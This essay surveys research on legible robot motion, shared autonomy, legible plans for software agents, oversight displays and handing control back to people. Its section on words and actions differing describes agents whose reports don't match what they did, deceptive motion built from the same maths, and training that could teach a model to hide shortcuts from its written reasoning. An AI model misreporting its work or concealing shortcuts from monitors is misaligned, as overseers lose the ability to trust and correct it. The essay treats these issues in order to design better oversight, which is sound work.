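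Participants worked out which cup the robot was reaching for 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 were faster. Their times showed no such difference on an earlier order, when the cups were far enough apart for a straight path to make the goal clear.

The whole job took slightly less time with legible motion, but the difference from predictable motion wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.27). In recordings, some participants who guessed early then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. An early signal saves less time if people don't yet trust it. They might stop checking after a few weeks with the same robot, but the experiment was too short to show this.

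Participants took significantly longer with functional motion than with predictable motion to work out which cup the robot was reaching for and to finish the order. They also rated functional motion lower, although the comparison put it at a disadvantage because the planner produces a different path each time and the researchers chose the least legible of a small set. Some participants thought the erratic movements had a purpose. One said that the robot had tricked them, and others thought it was searching for a cup.

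Participants also seem to have misremembered what they had expected. They tended to rate the legible motion as at least as close to their expectations as the predictable motion, even though the robot had moved predictably in the practice round. Some called the legible path direct or efficient, and said the straighter path had started towards the wrong cup. Ratings of predictability and legibility were strongly correlated (0.91).

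When 16 other people compared videos without having to guess a goal, about 70% said the predictable path was closer to what they had expected. The tea makers had apparently judged the motion they found easiest to work with to be the one they would have predicted. So asking users afterwards whether a robot moved as they expected may mainly show whether they found it easy to work with.

Twelve of the 18 participants preferred legible motion overall, but they felt equally safe with legible and predictable motion. Some later studies, summarised in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), did find that legible motion can improve people's comfort, trust and sense of safety.

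### Showing the user which goal the robot has guessed

In the tea study, the robot knew which cup to fetch, but a robot that shares control with its user has to guess what the user wants, and the user can't see the guess. If the mug and the glass are close together, the most efficient help looks the same for both. The user may keep steering needlessly after the robot has guessed correctly, or may not notice a wrong guess until the robot's hand is nearly at the wrong cup.

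Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, used legible motion to make the guess visible. Planning a whole path in advance wouldn't work here, because the user can push the joystick in any direction at any time. They therefore score one small movement at a time:

legibility of a movement = log P(movement | guessed goal) − log P(movement | closest rival)

A movement's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a user with the intended goal would make it, divided by the probability for the closest rival, which is the other goal that best explains the movement. Suppose users who want the glass would make a certain movement 20% of the time, and users who want the mug would make it 18% of the time. That movement scores 0.1 and barely distinguishes the two goals. A movement with probabilities of 15% and 5% scores 1.1, so it is much clearer even though users who want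 the glass make it less often.

The robot multiplies this score by a weight, adds a measure of how close the movement would bring it to the goal, and picks the movement with the highest total. A weight of zero gives ordinary shared autonomy.

The division of control also depends on the robot's guess about the user's goal. The user's command normally counts for 60% of the movement. As the robot's confidence in its guess rises above 60% and it gets closer to the goal, the user's share falls to a minimum of 20%. The robot takes over completely if the user lets go of the stick, so users can do this once they see that it has understood the goal.

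Twenty people tried this in a simulation. They used a game controller to steer a dot towards one of two targets close together on the far side of the screen. Each trial paused halfway through, and participants were asked whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred.

| | Ordinary shared autonomy | Medium legibility | High legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the robot had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
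| Correctly named the robot's guess | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| How intuitive it was (1–10) | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| How well they worked together (1–10) | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With ordinary assistance, people were about as accurate as a coin toss at naming the robot's guess. Medium legibility produced most of the improvement. High legibility made the movement more intuitive but did not raise the average rating of working together, and some participants found it too assertive.

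Liu and colleagues then tested a real arm with 15 people, who used it to reach for one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. Compared with ordinary shared autonomy, the legible version reduced the effort people put into steering by 27% and raised ratings of how intuitive the robot was from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10. But it also increased the average time per trial by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. Someone who finds a joystick tiring might accept the extra second in exchange for less steering.

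Both experiments used two targets in nearly the same direction, where ordinary assistance is most ambiguous. The gain would presumably be smaller if the targets were further apart. Liu and colleagues also didn't compare legible motion with a simpler solution, such as a light on the object the robot has chosen. They argue that a separate display needs extra hardware and draws the user's eyes away from the task.

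A more serious gap is that they didn't test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. A clear swing towards the wrong box might help the user notice the mistake sooner, but confidence also gives the robot more control. If the user's share were at its minimum of 20%, and the user steered left while the robot steered right at the same speed, the hand would move right at 60% of that speed until the user's input lowered the robot's confidence. In Dragan and Srinivasa's 2012 experiment, people stopped trusting an assertive robot after seeing it make mistakes, and legible motion might make such mistakes more memorable.

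### Straight lines, clutter and corridors

Some researchers have questioned whether exaggeration is the right way to show a goal. For *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* (2018), Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues first asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles while someone watched, and to make the target as clear as they could through movement alone. The participants reached more slowly, opened their hands fully earlier in the movement, and often changed their grip, for example by taking the further bottle from above. Hardly anyone exaggerated the movement by swinging wide, except in some layouts where one bottle partly blocked the other.

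The researchers then gave a simulated robot arm different combinations of these habits. Thirty people watched videos of the arm and stopped each one when they thought they knew the target. The table shows the average share of a video they needed, counting a wrong guess as the whole video.

| What the robot arm did | Share of the video needed |
|---|---|
| Plain movement | 53% |
| Exaggerated path only | 63% |
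| Changed grip only | 52% |
| Exaggerated path and changed grip | 49% |
| Exaggeration, changed grip, slower reach and earlier hand opening | 44% |

Exaggeration alone made people worse at guessing, but it seemed to help when the arm also changed its grip. This doesn't refute the earlier experiments, because viewers saw the arm on a flat screen from a single angle, which made depth hard to judge. The researchers also modelled the arm's path on one participant's movements instead of calculating the most legible path. But the result does show that swinging away from the wrong object isn't enough to make a goal clear, and that a hand can reveal its target in other ways.

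The robot's form may matter too. Kebüde and colleagues cite a 2016 comparison by Bodden and colleagues in which simple and straight movements could be as clear as legible ones, depending on how humanlike the robot was. That is consistent with the trouble Dragan and Srinivasa had with HERB. If people don't know how a machine would normally reach for a glass, they can't easily tell when its movement is exaggerated.

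Most of these experiments used only two objects. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people watch real robots reach for one of five evenly spaced objects or one of 20 crowded together. The robots used two planners designed for legibility, an existing one by Bodden and colleagues and a new one that steered the hand away from every object except the target.

With both planners, people's guesses were significantly further from the right object when the table was cluttered. Some of that is unavoidable, because 20 objects include more wrong choices than five. But the new planner did better than the other one on the cluttered table, while the two did about equally well on the tidy one, so a test on the tidy table alone would have missed the difference.

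When asked for suggestions, many participants wanted smoother movements or straight lines. They may have been right, but the experiment didn't test a planner that moved in straight lines. People's preferences are also an uncertain guide, since the tea makers described an indirect path as direct.

Sometimes people need to know a robot's route rather than its goal. A person who meets a robot in a corridor can see that it is heading for the other end, but wants to know which side it will pass on. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk back and forth along a corridor two metres wide while a robot came the other way. For each encounter, they measured how long before the closest point it became clear that the person and robot would pass at a comfortable distance.

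| What the robot's movement showed | Seconds before the closest point |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 |
| Its destination | 0.08 |
| A passing side chosen at random | 1.22 |
| A passing side adapted to the person (two methods) | 1.16 and 1.63 |

Showing the destination did no better than showing nothing, and people rated that robot the least competent. The robots that showed a side also did more to get out of the way, so clarity may not explain all of their advantage. But one of them picked its side at random, whatever the person preferred, and still settled the encounter almost a second earlier than a robot that showed nothing.

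In a second experiment, 45 other people listened to a recording and answered questions on a phone as they walked. They still settled encounters earlier with the robots that adapted their side, although they didn't rate those robots any better. Legible motion may therefore help people who are too busy to notice it, such as those who have to work near a machine without watching it constantly. A designer who relied on ratings would miss this benefit.

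### Models that learn when to exaggerate

Calculating a legible path from the formula requires scoring the best route to every goal from every point along the way, which is hard for an arm with many joints and obstacles around it. Researchers have therefore begun to train diffusion models on examples of more and less legible paths. These models generate a movement by refining random numbers.

*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) presents a model with an adjustable setting for how clearly a robot's path shows its goal. At 1 the model produces the clearest path, at 0 the most predictable, and at −1 the one that leaves the goal most ambiguous. A robot could use values near 1 when working with someone, near 0 when time is short, and near −1 to hide its goal. At the clearest setting, the model did about as well as Legibility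 Diffuser, a 2024 method that always aims for the most legible path.

*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) lets the software choose the setting. The software draws an ellipse around the space between the robot and its target. If another object is inside the ellipse, the robot exaggerates its motion. Otherwise, it takes an efficient path. The tea study supports this idea, since legible motion brought no benefit when the cups were far apart.

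To teach the two styles, the researchers left a trained diffusion model unchanged and added two small networks. One learned from the most legible 20% of the example movements and the other from the most efficient 20%. The score combined efficiency with distance from the wrong object, and gave distance more weight when the objects were close together. In simulated reaching, the new method scored 0.58 in ambiguous scenes, slightly below Legibility Diffuser's 0.61. In clear scenes it scored 0.74, compared with Legibility Diffuser's 0.43, because it didn't exaggerate its movements unnecessarily.

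The method also worked on a real arm, but took about five seconds to generate a movement. That is acceptable for a robot fetching a cup by itself, but much too slow for one that has to respond to a joystick many times a second.

Neither group tested its method on people. Both relied on scores that reward a path for staying away from the wrong object, which show only that the models can control the shape of a path. The earlier experiments give reasons to doubt such scores. People who saw very wide swings suspected that the dot was going to neither object, and Kebüde and colleagues' exaggerated path made guesses worse.

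### Motion compared with words

A robot can also announce what it is about to do. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot in situations such as meeting a pedestrian or approaching a turn, then asked them to choose from a list what it would do next.

| How the robot signalled | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No signal | about 14% |
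| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Spoken words | about 82% |
| Written words | about 88% |

The comparison's setup somewhat favours words. The text and speech stated the next action, while the researchers hadn't optimised the body movements to be legible. Viewers also watched a video, so they didn't have to contend with street noise or read a small display from across the road. Even so, the gap is large, and adding a matching body movement to the words didn't make predictions more accurate.

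Body movement roughly tripled the share of correct predictions, but people were slightly less confident in their answers than when the robot gave no signal (about 4.2 out of 7, compared with 4.7). With speech or text, confidence rose above 5.5.

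## Showing what a software agent is about to do

A software agent can choose the order of its actions to reveal its goal early, much as a robot arm can by swinging wide of the cup it isn't reaching for. It can also describe its plans in words, which are usually clearer, but its actions may not match the description.

### Steps that tell two goals apart

Suppose the user who typed "tidy the Alder folder" is watching the agent's steps appear on the screen. At first, the user thinks the agent is equally likely to archive the old drafts or delete them. Each step changes that estimate according to how much more often an agent with one goal would take it than an agent with the other. The probabilities below are illustrative.

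| What the user sees | Probability if archiving | Probability if deleting | Chance that the agent is archiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lists the old files | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| It creates an archive folder | 0.6 | 0.05 | 92% |
| It writes a list headed "to delete" | 0.02 | 0.3 | 6% |
| It starts work without creating a folder | 0.4 | 0.95 | 30% |

Almost any agent would list the old files, so the user learns nothing about the agent's plan from that step. An agent that is going to archive the files is 12 times as likely to create an archive folder as one that isn't. If both plans were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the agent is going to archive is now 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.05), or 92%, by Bayes' rule. Liu and colleagues scored single movements of a robot arm by the natural logarithm of this likelihood ratio. The same score works here, with 0 for listing the files and about 2.5 for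 creating the folder.

When an agent plans, it can look for a step that is easy to undo and much more likely under its own goal than under the alternatives, and take that step early, before anything that is hard to undo. If it is going to archive a user's drafts, it can create the empty folder before it opens any files, not just before it moves them. A user who wanted the drafts deleted can then object at once, and removing an empty folder takes a second. A robot arm usually has to travel further to make its goal clear, but this agent only reorders work it had to do anyway.

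An agent that is going to delete has fewer ways to show it. It could write the list described in the third row, but that is extra work, and the list is really a message to the user saved as a file. The last row shows that a missing step can also be informative, but only to a user who knows what an archiving agent would normally have done by then.

### Legible plans in simulated tasks

Researchers on planning have developed the same idea for longer tasks. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, give the example of two partners assembling a cabinet. If one of them collects all the pieces of the frame before joining any, the other can see that the drawers are free to work on. In their method, an agent earns a reward for each action:

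legible reward = P(true goal | current situation and action)

The agent plans to maximize this reward over the whole task. The formula assumes an observer who judges each action without remembering the earlier ones. That suits a user who glances at the screen once, but it underestimates what someone who has followed the whole run would know.

Faria and colleagues tested the method on simulated teams of two. Only the leader knew the order of the targets, and the follower had to infer it from the leader's moves. In one task, the two had to meet at each of six food items on a grid. With a legible leader, the follower identified the next item 8 to 17 steps sooner on the three largest grids, and up to about one step sooner on the smaller ones. The team finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grid sizes.

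In another task, the pair chased seven fleeing prey. On the smallest grid, the legible leader's team caught them all in about 90 steps, compared with 113 for an ordinary team. It had no advantage on the two larger grids, perhaps because the leader's detours to signal its goal gave the prey time to cluster. Both players were programs, and the follower inferred goals with Bayes' rule. A person reading an agent's steps might draw different conclusions or fail to draw any.

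The extra length a legible plan needs also varies a good deal between tasks. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, generated up to 200 plans for each of a set of standard planning problems. They used a model of an observer to score how clearly each plan revealed its goal after every step, then compared the most legible plan with the shortest. In a problem about network intrusion, the two were equally clear. In one about deliveries, the most legible plan scored three times as high as the shortest but was 3.2 times as long. In one about stacking blocks, it was 6.2 times as long.

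Part of the extra length came from loops of actions that only raised the score, as if an agent kept creating and removing its archive folder. A small penalty for length mostly fixed this in the delivery problem, where plans were then 17% longer than the shortest plans and still scored 43% higher. The block-stacking plans remained two and a half times as long as necessary.

Persiani and Hellström also simulated observers who missed some of the actions and details. When the observer missed 80% of these, the gain in the delivery problem shrank from threefold to 15%. Users who see only part of an agent's work may therefore get little from a carefully ordered plan.

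An agent's plan also has to be legible to the user, who may know less than the agent does. In Persiani and Hellström's example, a scout robot searches a building while a commander follows it on a map that shows no obstacles. The robot takes a slower route over some obstacles because, on the commander's map, that route points more clearly to one room. Similarly, an agent might learn from a company's files that old documents go in a folder called "zz_2". A user who doesn't know this wouldn't understand why the agent was moving drafts there.

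### Predicting the rest of the plan

Sometimes the user knows the goal but not how the agent will reach it. Someone who has asked an agent to archive the old drafts may still wonder which files it counts as old. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, measure how well the first t actions of a plan reveal the others:

t-predictability = P(remaining actions | goal and first t actions)

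In one example, a robot has to visit five targets. The shortest route starts at target 5, which makes target 4 the obvious next stop but leaves the order of the other three unclear. Starting at target 1 makes the route longer, but people can easily guess that the robot will continue to 2, 3, 4 and 5.

In an online experiment, 200 people saw none, one or two of a robot's stops and predicted the rest. They generally did best when the software had planned the route for the number of stops they saw. However, routes planned for two stops often began strangely, and some people found them confusing or frustrating even though they predicted the rest well. Another 14 people worked with a real robot, steering a small robot of their own to disable sensors before the other robot arrived. They succeeded more often when the other robot's first stop made the rest predictable, and 12 of them preferred that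 robot to one that took the shortest route.

For a software agent, this kind of predictability often takes no extra work. If it archives drafts in alphabetical order, a user who has watched it archive versions 1 and 2 of the budget can guess that version 3 is next and stop the agent if that version should stay. Archiving the files in order of size gives the same result but leaves the user no pattern to follow.

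The planning book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) recommends that, when observers know the goal but have only a partial view of the actions, an agent choose a plan for which all the action sequences consistent with that view are similar. Suppose a notification shows only that the agent has changed 14 files. If the agent always makes the same kind of change, the user can guess what happened to all of them. If it has moved nine, renamed three and deleted two, the user can infer very little from the total.

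### When no early step helps

An early signal is useful only if someone sees it in time. A robot's hand takes a few seconds to cross a table, which gives the user a chance to react. A software agent can create a folder and delete 14 files within one second, so it has to pause after the signal or wait until the user responds. Waiting for a response turns the signal into an approval prompt. If the user is away for the afternoon, no order of steps will help, and the agent needs to leave a message the user can read later.

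In other cases, no harmless step shows which goal the agent is pursuing. Suppose a shop's employee tells an agent to refund a customer. The agent looks up the order, checks the refund policy, and calls a payment tool with an amount. Only that last call shows whether the agent is refunding the whole price or just the delivery charge, and it also sends the money. A designer can add a harmless step by splitting the tool in two, so that one call prepares the refund and another sends it. Without such a step, the agent has to say what it is about to do.

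### What each display costs the reader

Designers can show an agent's intentions and work in several ways, and each takes a different kind of effort to read.

| Display | When the user sees it | Cost to the reader | What the user can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Before the agent starts | Reading, and thinking about choices that may never come up | Anything the agent discovers on the way |
| Preview of a change | Just before one action | An interruption and some close reading | How the change fits into the whole task |
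| Live view | While the agent works | Constant attention | Whatever happens when the user looks away |
| Action trace | During the task or afterwards | Long, repetitive reading | Options the agent never considered |
| Summary | After the task | A few seconds | Details, and any chance to prevent a mistake |

Researchers at Apple asked people what they would want from these displays. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine agents that operate a computer's screen and discussed the designs with eight practitioners. They then had 20 people book holiday accommodation or shop online with what appeared to be an agent but was a researcher controlling the browser from another room. On some tasks, the researcher deliberately got stuck in a loop or chose the wrong option.

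Participants wanted the agent's actions to be visible on screen, but they generally agreed that they wouldn't watch closely in everyday use, since watching would save them little time. When they weren't watching, they wanted to know how far the agent had got, how long it would take, and whether each step had worked. Several pointed out that an interrupt button doesn't help someone who isn't watching.

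Some people always wanted to see a plan, to check that the agent had understood them. Others wanted one only for long, risky or unfamiliar tasks. People also asked for plans that highlight risky steps, such as payments, and for a clear notice whenever the agent departed from a plan they had accepted.

One participant did not want the trace to report that the agent was clicking the only button on a page, but wanted to see every point where the agent had to make a decision. The likelihood ratio supports this preference, because clicking the only button is about equally likely under every goal and so scores close to zero, like listing the Alder files. Such scores could determine which steps a display shows by default and which it hides until the user asks. Other participants wanted to see the paths the agent had not taken, so that they would know how far to send it back after a mistake.

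These are the opinions of people at a large technology company who had all already seen, read about or used such agents. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure which displays help people notice mistakes, and they avoid recommending one design over another.

### Plans that users can edit

Users can act on what they read in an agent's plan if they are able to change it. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system from Microsoft Research that lets them do so. Before it starts a task, the system writes a short list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in a message, or accept the plan. While the agent works, the user can watch its browser, and the system collapses the details of each completed step under a heading.

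Twelve people tried the system on three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes, and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. They often edited plans to add preferences, and found this easy. But some found the plans wordy, with several ideas packed into one step, and three complained that the agent hadn't taken their changes into account. Ignoring an edit may do more harm than offering no plan to edit, because a user who has corrected a plan has good reason to think the problem is solved.

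Mozannar and colleagues also replaced the user with a language model on 162 test questions that required web searches, files and code. The agent alone answered 30.3% correctly. When the simulated user could read a plan that a person had written for each question, accuracy rose to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help during only 10% of the tasks. In 18% of tasks, the simulated user had to supply the final answer because the agent gave none. The comparison shows that an agent can benefit from what a user knows, but not that real users would spot the faults in a plan.

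A larger experiment had more mixed results. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The researchers varied whether people took part in planning, in carrying out the plan, or in both. Taking part helped people repair poor plans and correct errors, which improved the outcomes. But it also took considerable mental effort and left people less confident in their decisions, and on some tasks their edits made the plan worse.

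He and colleagues suggest that a plausible plan can lead people to trust an agent that is wrong. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that planning reduced the number of problematic actions more reliably than it helped people correct them. "Move outdated drafts to the archive" is a sensible step in any plan for the Alder folder, but the user can't judge what the agent counts as "outdated" until it has picked out particular files. A preview that names the 14 files takes longer to read but lets the user check each one.

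### What people find in a trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The tasks and many of the quotations in the first study match those in the Magentic-UI study, so it appears to use the same sessions and its findings aren't independent evidence. But it adds a count of the mistakes that weren't caught.

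People and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipes in five of ten, and the aquarium prices in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. The agent's trace was long and repetitive, and many people looked at it only if the final answer seemed odd.

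For the next study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A written summary linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for the answer, with a tick beside each completed requirement. Participants then judged whether finished answers were correct.

| Display | Wrong answers spotted | Right answers accepted | Average time per answer |
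|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Summary with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, and each display came with different questions, so the ranking is tentative. People's explanations are consistent with it, however. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows that the agent opened a page of reviews, for example, but not whether it read the right review. The specification directed people's attention to the result, though some found it hard to follow without the order of events and went back to the full trace.

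The final study combined the two in an interface that placed the requirements and assumptions below the full trace and linked each to the relevant text and screenshots. The interface also marked requirements as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants used both this interface and the ordinary trace, with about five minutes for each answer.

People took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new interface, compared with 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%. The reported averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the small improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. People were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted with the new interface, rating their confidence 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the old one.

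With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Participants could also use a web browser freely, and many checked the answer by doing the task themselves, which probably reduced any difference between the displays. Few people would do that every day. But participants in both studies liked seeing the assumptions, and a list of them takes little time to read. For the Alder folder, "I treated every file last edited before March as outdated" would probably help a user more than 60 lines listing the files the agent had opened.

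### When words and actions differ

A robot's movement is part of the task it is doing, so a hand moving towards a glass has already begun to fetch it, whatever the robot says. By contrast, a software agent's plan, commentary and closing summary are text that the model writes alongside its actions, and nothing in the basic agent loop ensures that the text matches the actions.

A clearer layout can't correct a false report, and may make it more convincing. In one of the pizza orders, a participant added garlic puffs and fries and believed the trace when it reported that the agent had put three items in the cart, but the cart contained only two. The specifications had the same weakness. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based the marks on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the trace wrongly described it as complete.

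Dragan's 2015 doctoral thesis showed that the mathematics of legible motion can also produce deceptive motion, if the path is chosen to make a false goal, rather than the true one, seem as probable as possible to an observer. An arm fetching the glass might head for the mug and turn away late. Persiani and Hellström describe similar work on plans made of separate actions, including a method that reveals a goal to allies while hiding it from opponents.

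The same trick would work on the Alder calculation. Creating an archive folder raises the probability of archiving to 92% only because agents that delete files rarely create one. If they created one as often as agents that archive files, the probability would stay at 50%. A signal can also mislead unintentionally. An agent might create the archive folder, find that the disk is full, and delete the drafts to finish the task.

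A robot arm that misleads people about its goal eventually reveals it, because it has to move to the glass to fetch it, but a software agent's false message can go uncorrected indefinitely. For example, "I have archived 14 drafts" can stay in a chat window for months even though the agent deleted one of them, and the user may not find out until they need the file.

Many agents also show reasoning that the model writes before it acts. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a model's explanations may not reflect the process behind them, so users who treat this reasoning as a direct view of how the model reached its decision may be misled. Some kinds of training could make the reasoning less reliable. For example, a model might take a shortcut, such as guessing a price instead of looking it up, in 100 of 2,000 runs and mention it in its reasoning in 90 of them.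 If a developer then penalises the model for every shortcut its reasoning mentions, the model could take fewer shortcuts, but it could also take just as many and mention only 60. Someone who counted the shortcuts in the reasoning would think the model had improved by a third, although its behaviour hadn't changed.

### Building the display from records

A safer display uses the model's tool calls, the differences between files before and after the task, and the logs that other software keeps, rather than the model's commentary. For the Alder folder, ordinary code can compare the list of files before and after the task and display "13 moved, 1 deleted", even if the agent reports archiving 14 drafts. Code can also preview a command by working out what it would change before running it.

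The record has to be close enough to the effect to show what changed. A log entry showing that the agent ran a script called "tidy" doesn't reveal what the script did, but the file system can show which files disappeared. A log of three clicks on "add to cart" would still have misled the participant with the pizza order, so the display needed to take its information from the cart itself.

Tool designers can supply other facts that don't depend on the agent's account. In Magentic-UI, developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, and scrolling never is. A display could use such labels to put deletions and messages at the top and collapse everything the user can easily undo. Users need this sorting because complete records are even longer than traces, and nobody will read a list of 4,000 changed files. If a language model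 condenses the list, its summary may contain the same errors as the agent's own account, so ordinary code should produce at least the counts and the list of irreversible actions.

Records show that the agent moved the March budget, but not that it mistook the final version for a draft. They also can't show an intention before the agent has turned it into a command, though written reasoning sometimes can. If an agent writes that the user probably wants outdated drafts deleted, the user can correct the agent before any file is at risk.

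This is a good reason to keep reading the reasoning, even though it is incomplete. In the example of the model that takes shortcuts, 5% of all runs contain one. If the model never mentions a shortcut it didn't take, then before the penalty 1,910 runs mention no shortcut, and ten of those (about 0.5%) contain one. After the penalty, 1,940 runs mention none, and 40 of those (about 2%) contain one. Both rates are below 5%, so the reasoning is informative in both cases, but the penalty roughly quadruples the risk that a run contains a shortcut when its reasoning mentions none. A developer who wants the reasoning to stay useful therefore has a good reason not to penalise what the model writes there.

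A designer can therefore show both and have software compare them where possible. The agent could declare "14 moves, no deletions" in a fixed format before changing anything in the Alder folder. If one of its commands would delete a file, the software could block that command and show the user which file.

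## Handing control back to a person

When software blocks an agent's command, or the agent reaches a choice it can't settle, the user has to take over work they haven't been doing. Long before software agents existed, engineers knew from factories and aircraft how badly this can go. The person takes over late and out of practice, usually because something has already gone wrong.

### Why watching is poor preparation

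*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in process plants, where computers ran normal operations and people took over in abnormal ones. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, whose share of the work is therefore small but includes some of the hardest parts.

Skills also fade without use. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments. After months of only monitoring, the same operator may overshoot, correct too far and make the output swing around its target. The operator then can't easily tell whether a fault or their own corrections caused the swings. People usually take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation, and by then their skill has faded.

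People taking over also need *situation awareness*, an understanding of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. According to Bainbridge, operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. People with poor situation awareness take longer to decide what to do after automation fails, and how much awareness they lose depends a good deal on how much control they kept.

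Telling people to watch more closely doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't help much either, since they can copy numbers without taking them in.

The user of a software agent is in a similar position. When the agent tidying the Alder folder asks for help with the one file that is hard to classify, it has already dealt with the easy drafts, and the user may not have opened the folder for weeks.

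### Drivers who take back the wheel

Researchers have measured handoffs most thoroughly in automated cars. Some of these cars let drivers read or watch a film but require them to take over when the car reaches its limits. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. It defined takeover time as the time from a warning or hazard until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button.

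The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had little reason to hurry. Some studies also compared two conditions directly:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Doing a visual task hands-free, compared with no task | 0.29 s slower |
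| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert* | 1.19 s slower |
| Warning by sound or vibration, compared with a visual warning only* | 1.41 s faster |
| Taking over for the second time, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 s slower |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

The last row is a reason not to treat speed as the goal. Drivers who have more time use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. A very fast takeover may mean the driver was in danger, and Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which hurried drivers braked or steered violently. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded.

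Drivers also need time to regain good control of the car after they take the wheel. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) reports on 37 drivers on a simulated motorway. In one condition the automation switched off every six minutes, and in the other it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for at least ten seconds. In both, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car's position in its lane, enough time to travel more than a kilometre at 70 miles an hour. After the first ten seconds or so, their steering was steadier if the automation had switched off at regular intervals, when they could expect it.

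Averages are also a poor guide to how much warning to give. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Some of the variation comes from differences between drivers. *Highly automated driving* (2025) found that working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, was the most important predictor of whether a driver took over successfully.

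*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no fixed warning time suits every driver. Experiments often give distracted drivers seven seconds' warning, which may be too little for many of them. The warning times that studies recommended were about six seconds longer than the average takeover time. But drivers may dismiss a very early warning as a false alarm, so Liang and colleagues suggest that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer.

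The gap between a first response and real control probably exists in software too, though the number of seconds won't carry over. A user who clicks "take over" three seconds after a notification has shown only that they saw it. A company that tried to improve handoffs by shortening that response time could easily make them worse.

### Stopping before the user catches up

A software agent, unlike a moving car, can usually wait while its user works out what is happening. Suppose an agent working in a folder acts every three seconds and its user needs a minute to catch up. If the agent doesn't wait, it will take 20 more actions before the user is ready to decide, and the user's decision will be based on what the folder contained before those actions.

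The user may also need much longer than a minute. If the user is 100 actions behind and takes two seconds to read about each one, catching up takes three minutes and 20 seconds with the agent halted. If the agent keeps working at one action every three seconds, catching up takes ten minutes, because the agent takes 200 more actions in the meantime. A user who needs three seconds or more per action can't catch up until the agent stops.

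So the agent should halt first. The rest of a workable procedure follows from what people lack when they take over. In this example, the agent is archiving 14 drafts by copying each file, checking the copy and then removing the original:

1. **Stop at a safe point.** The agent shouldn't stop partway through copying a file. It can stop after making the copy, because the original is still there.
2. **Say what is done, half done and not started.** "Nine drafts are in the archive. One is in both places. Four are untouched." The half-done draft matters most, because someone looking in either folder would get the wrong idea.
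3. **Say what decision is needed.** "The tenth draft has comments that your lawyer added last week. Should it stay in the Alder folder?"
4. **Leave the user something that works.** The user should be able to open, edit and move every file, and undo the nine moves. The operator of MIT's undersea arm got a mismatched control stick instead.
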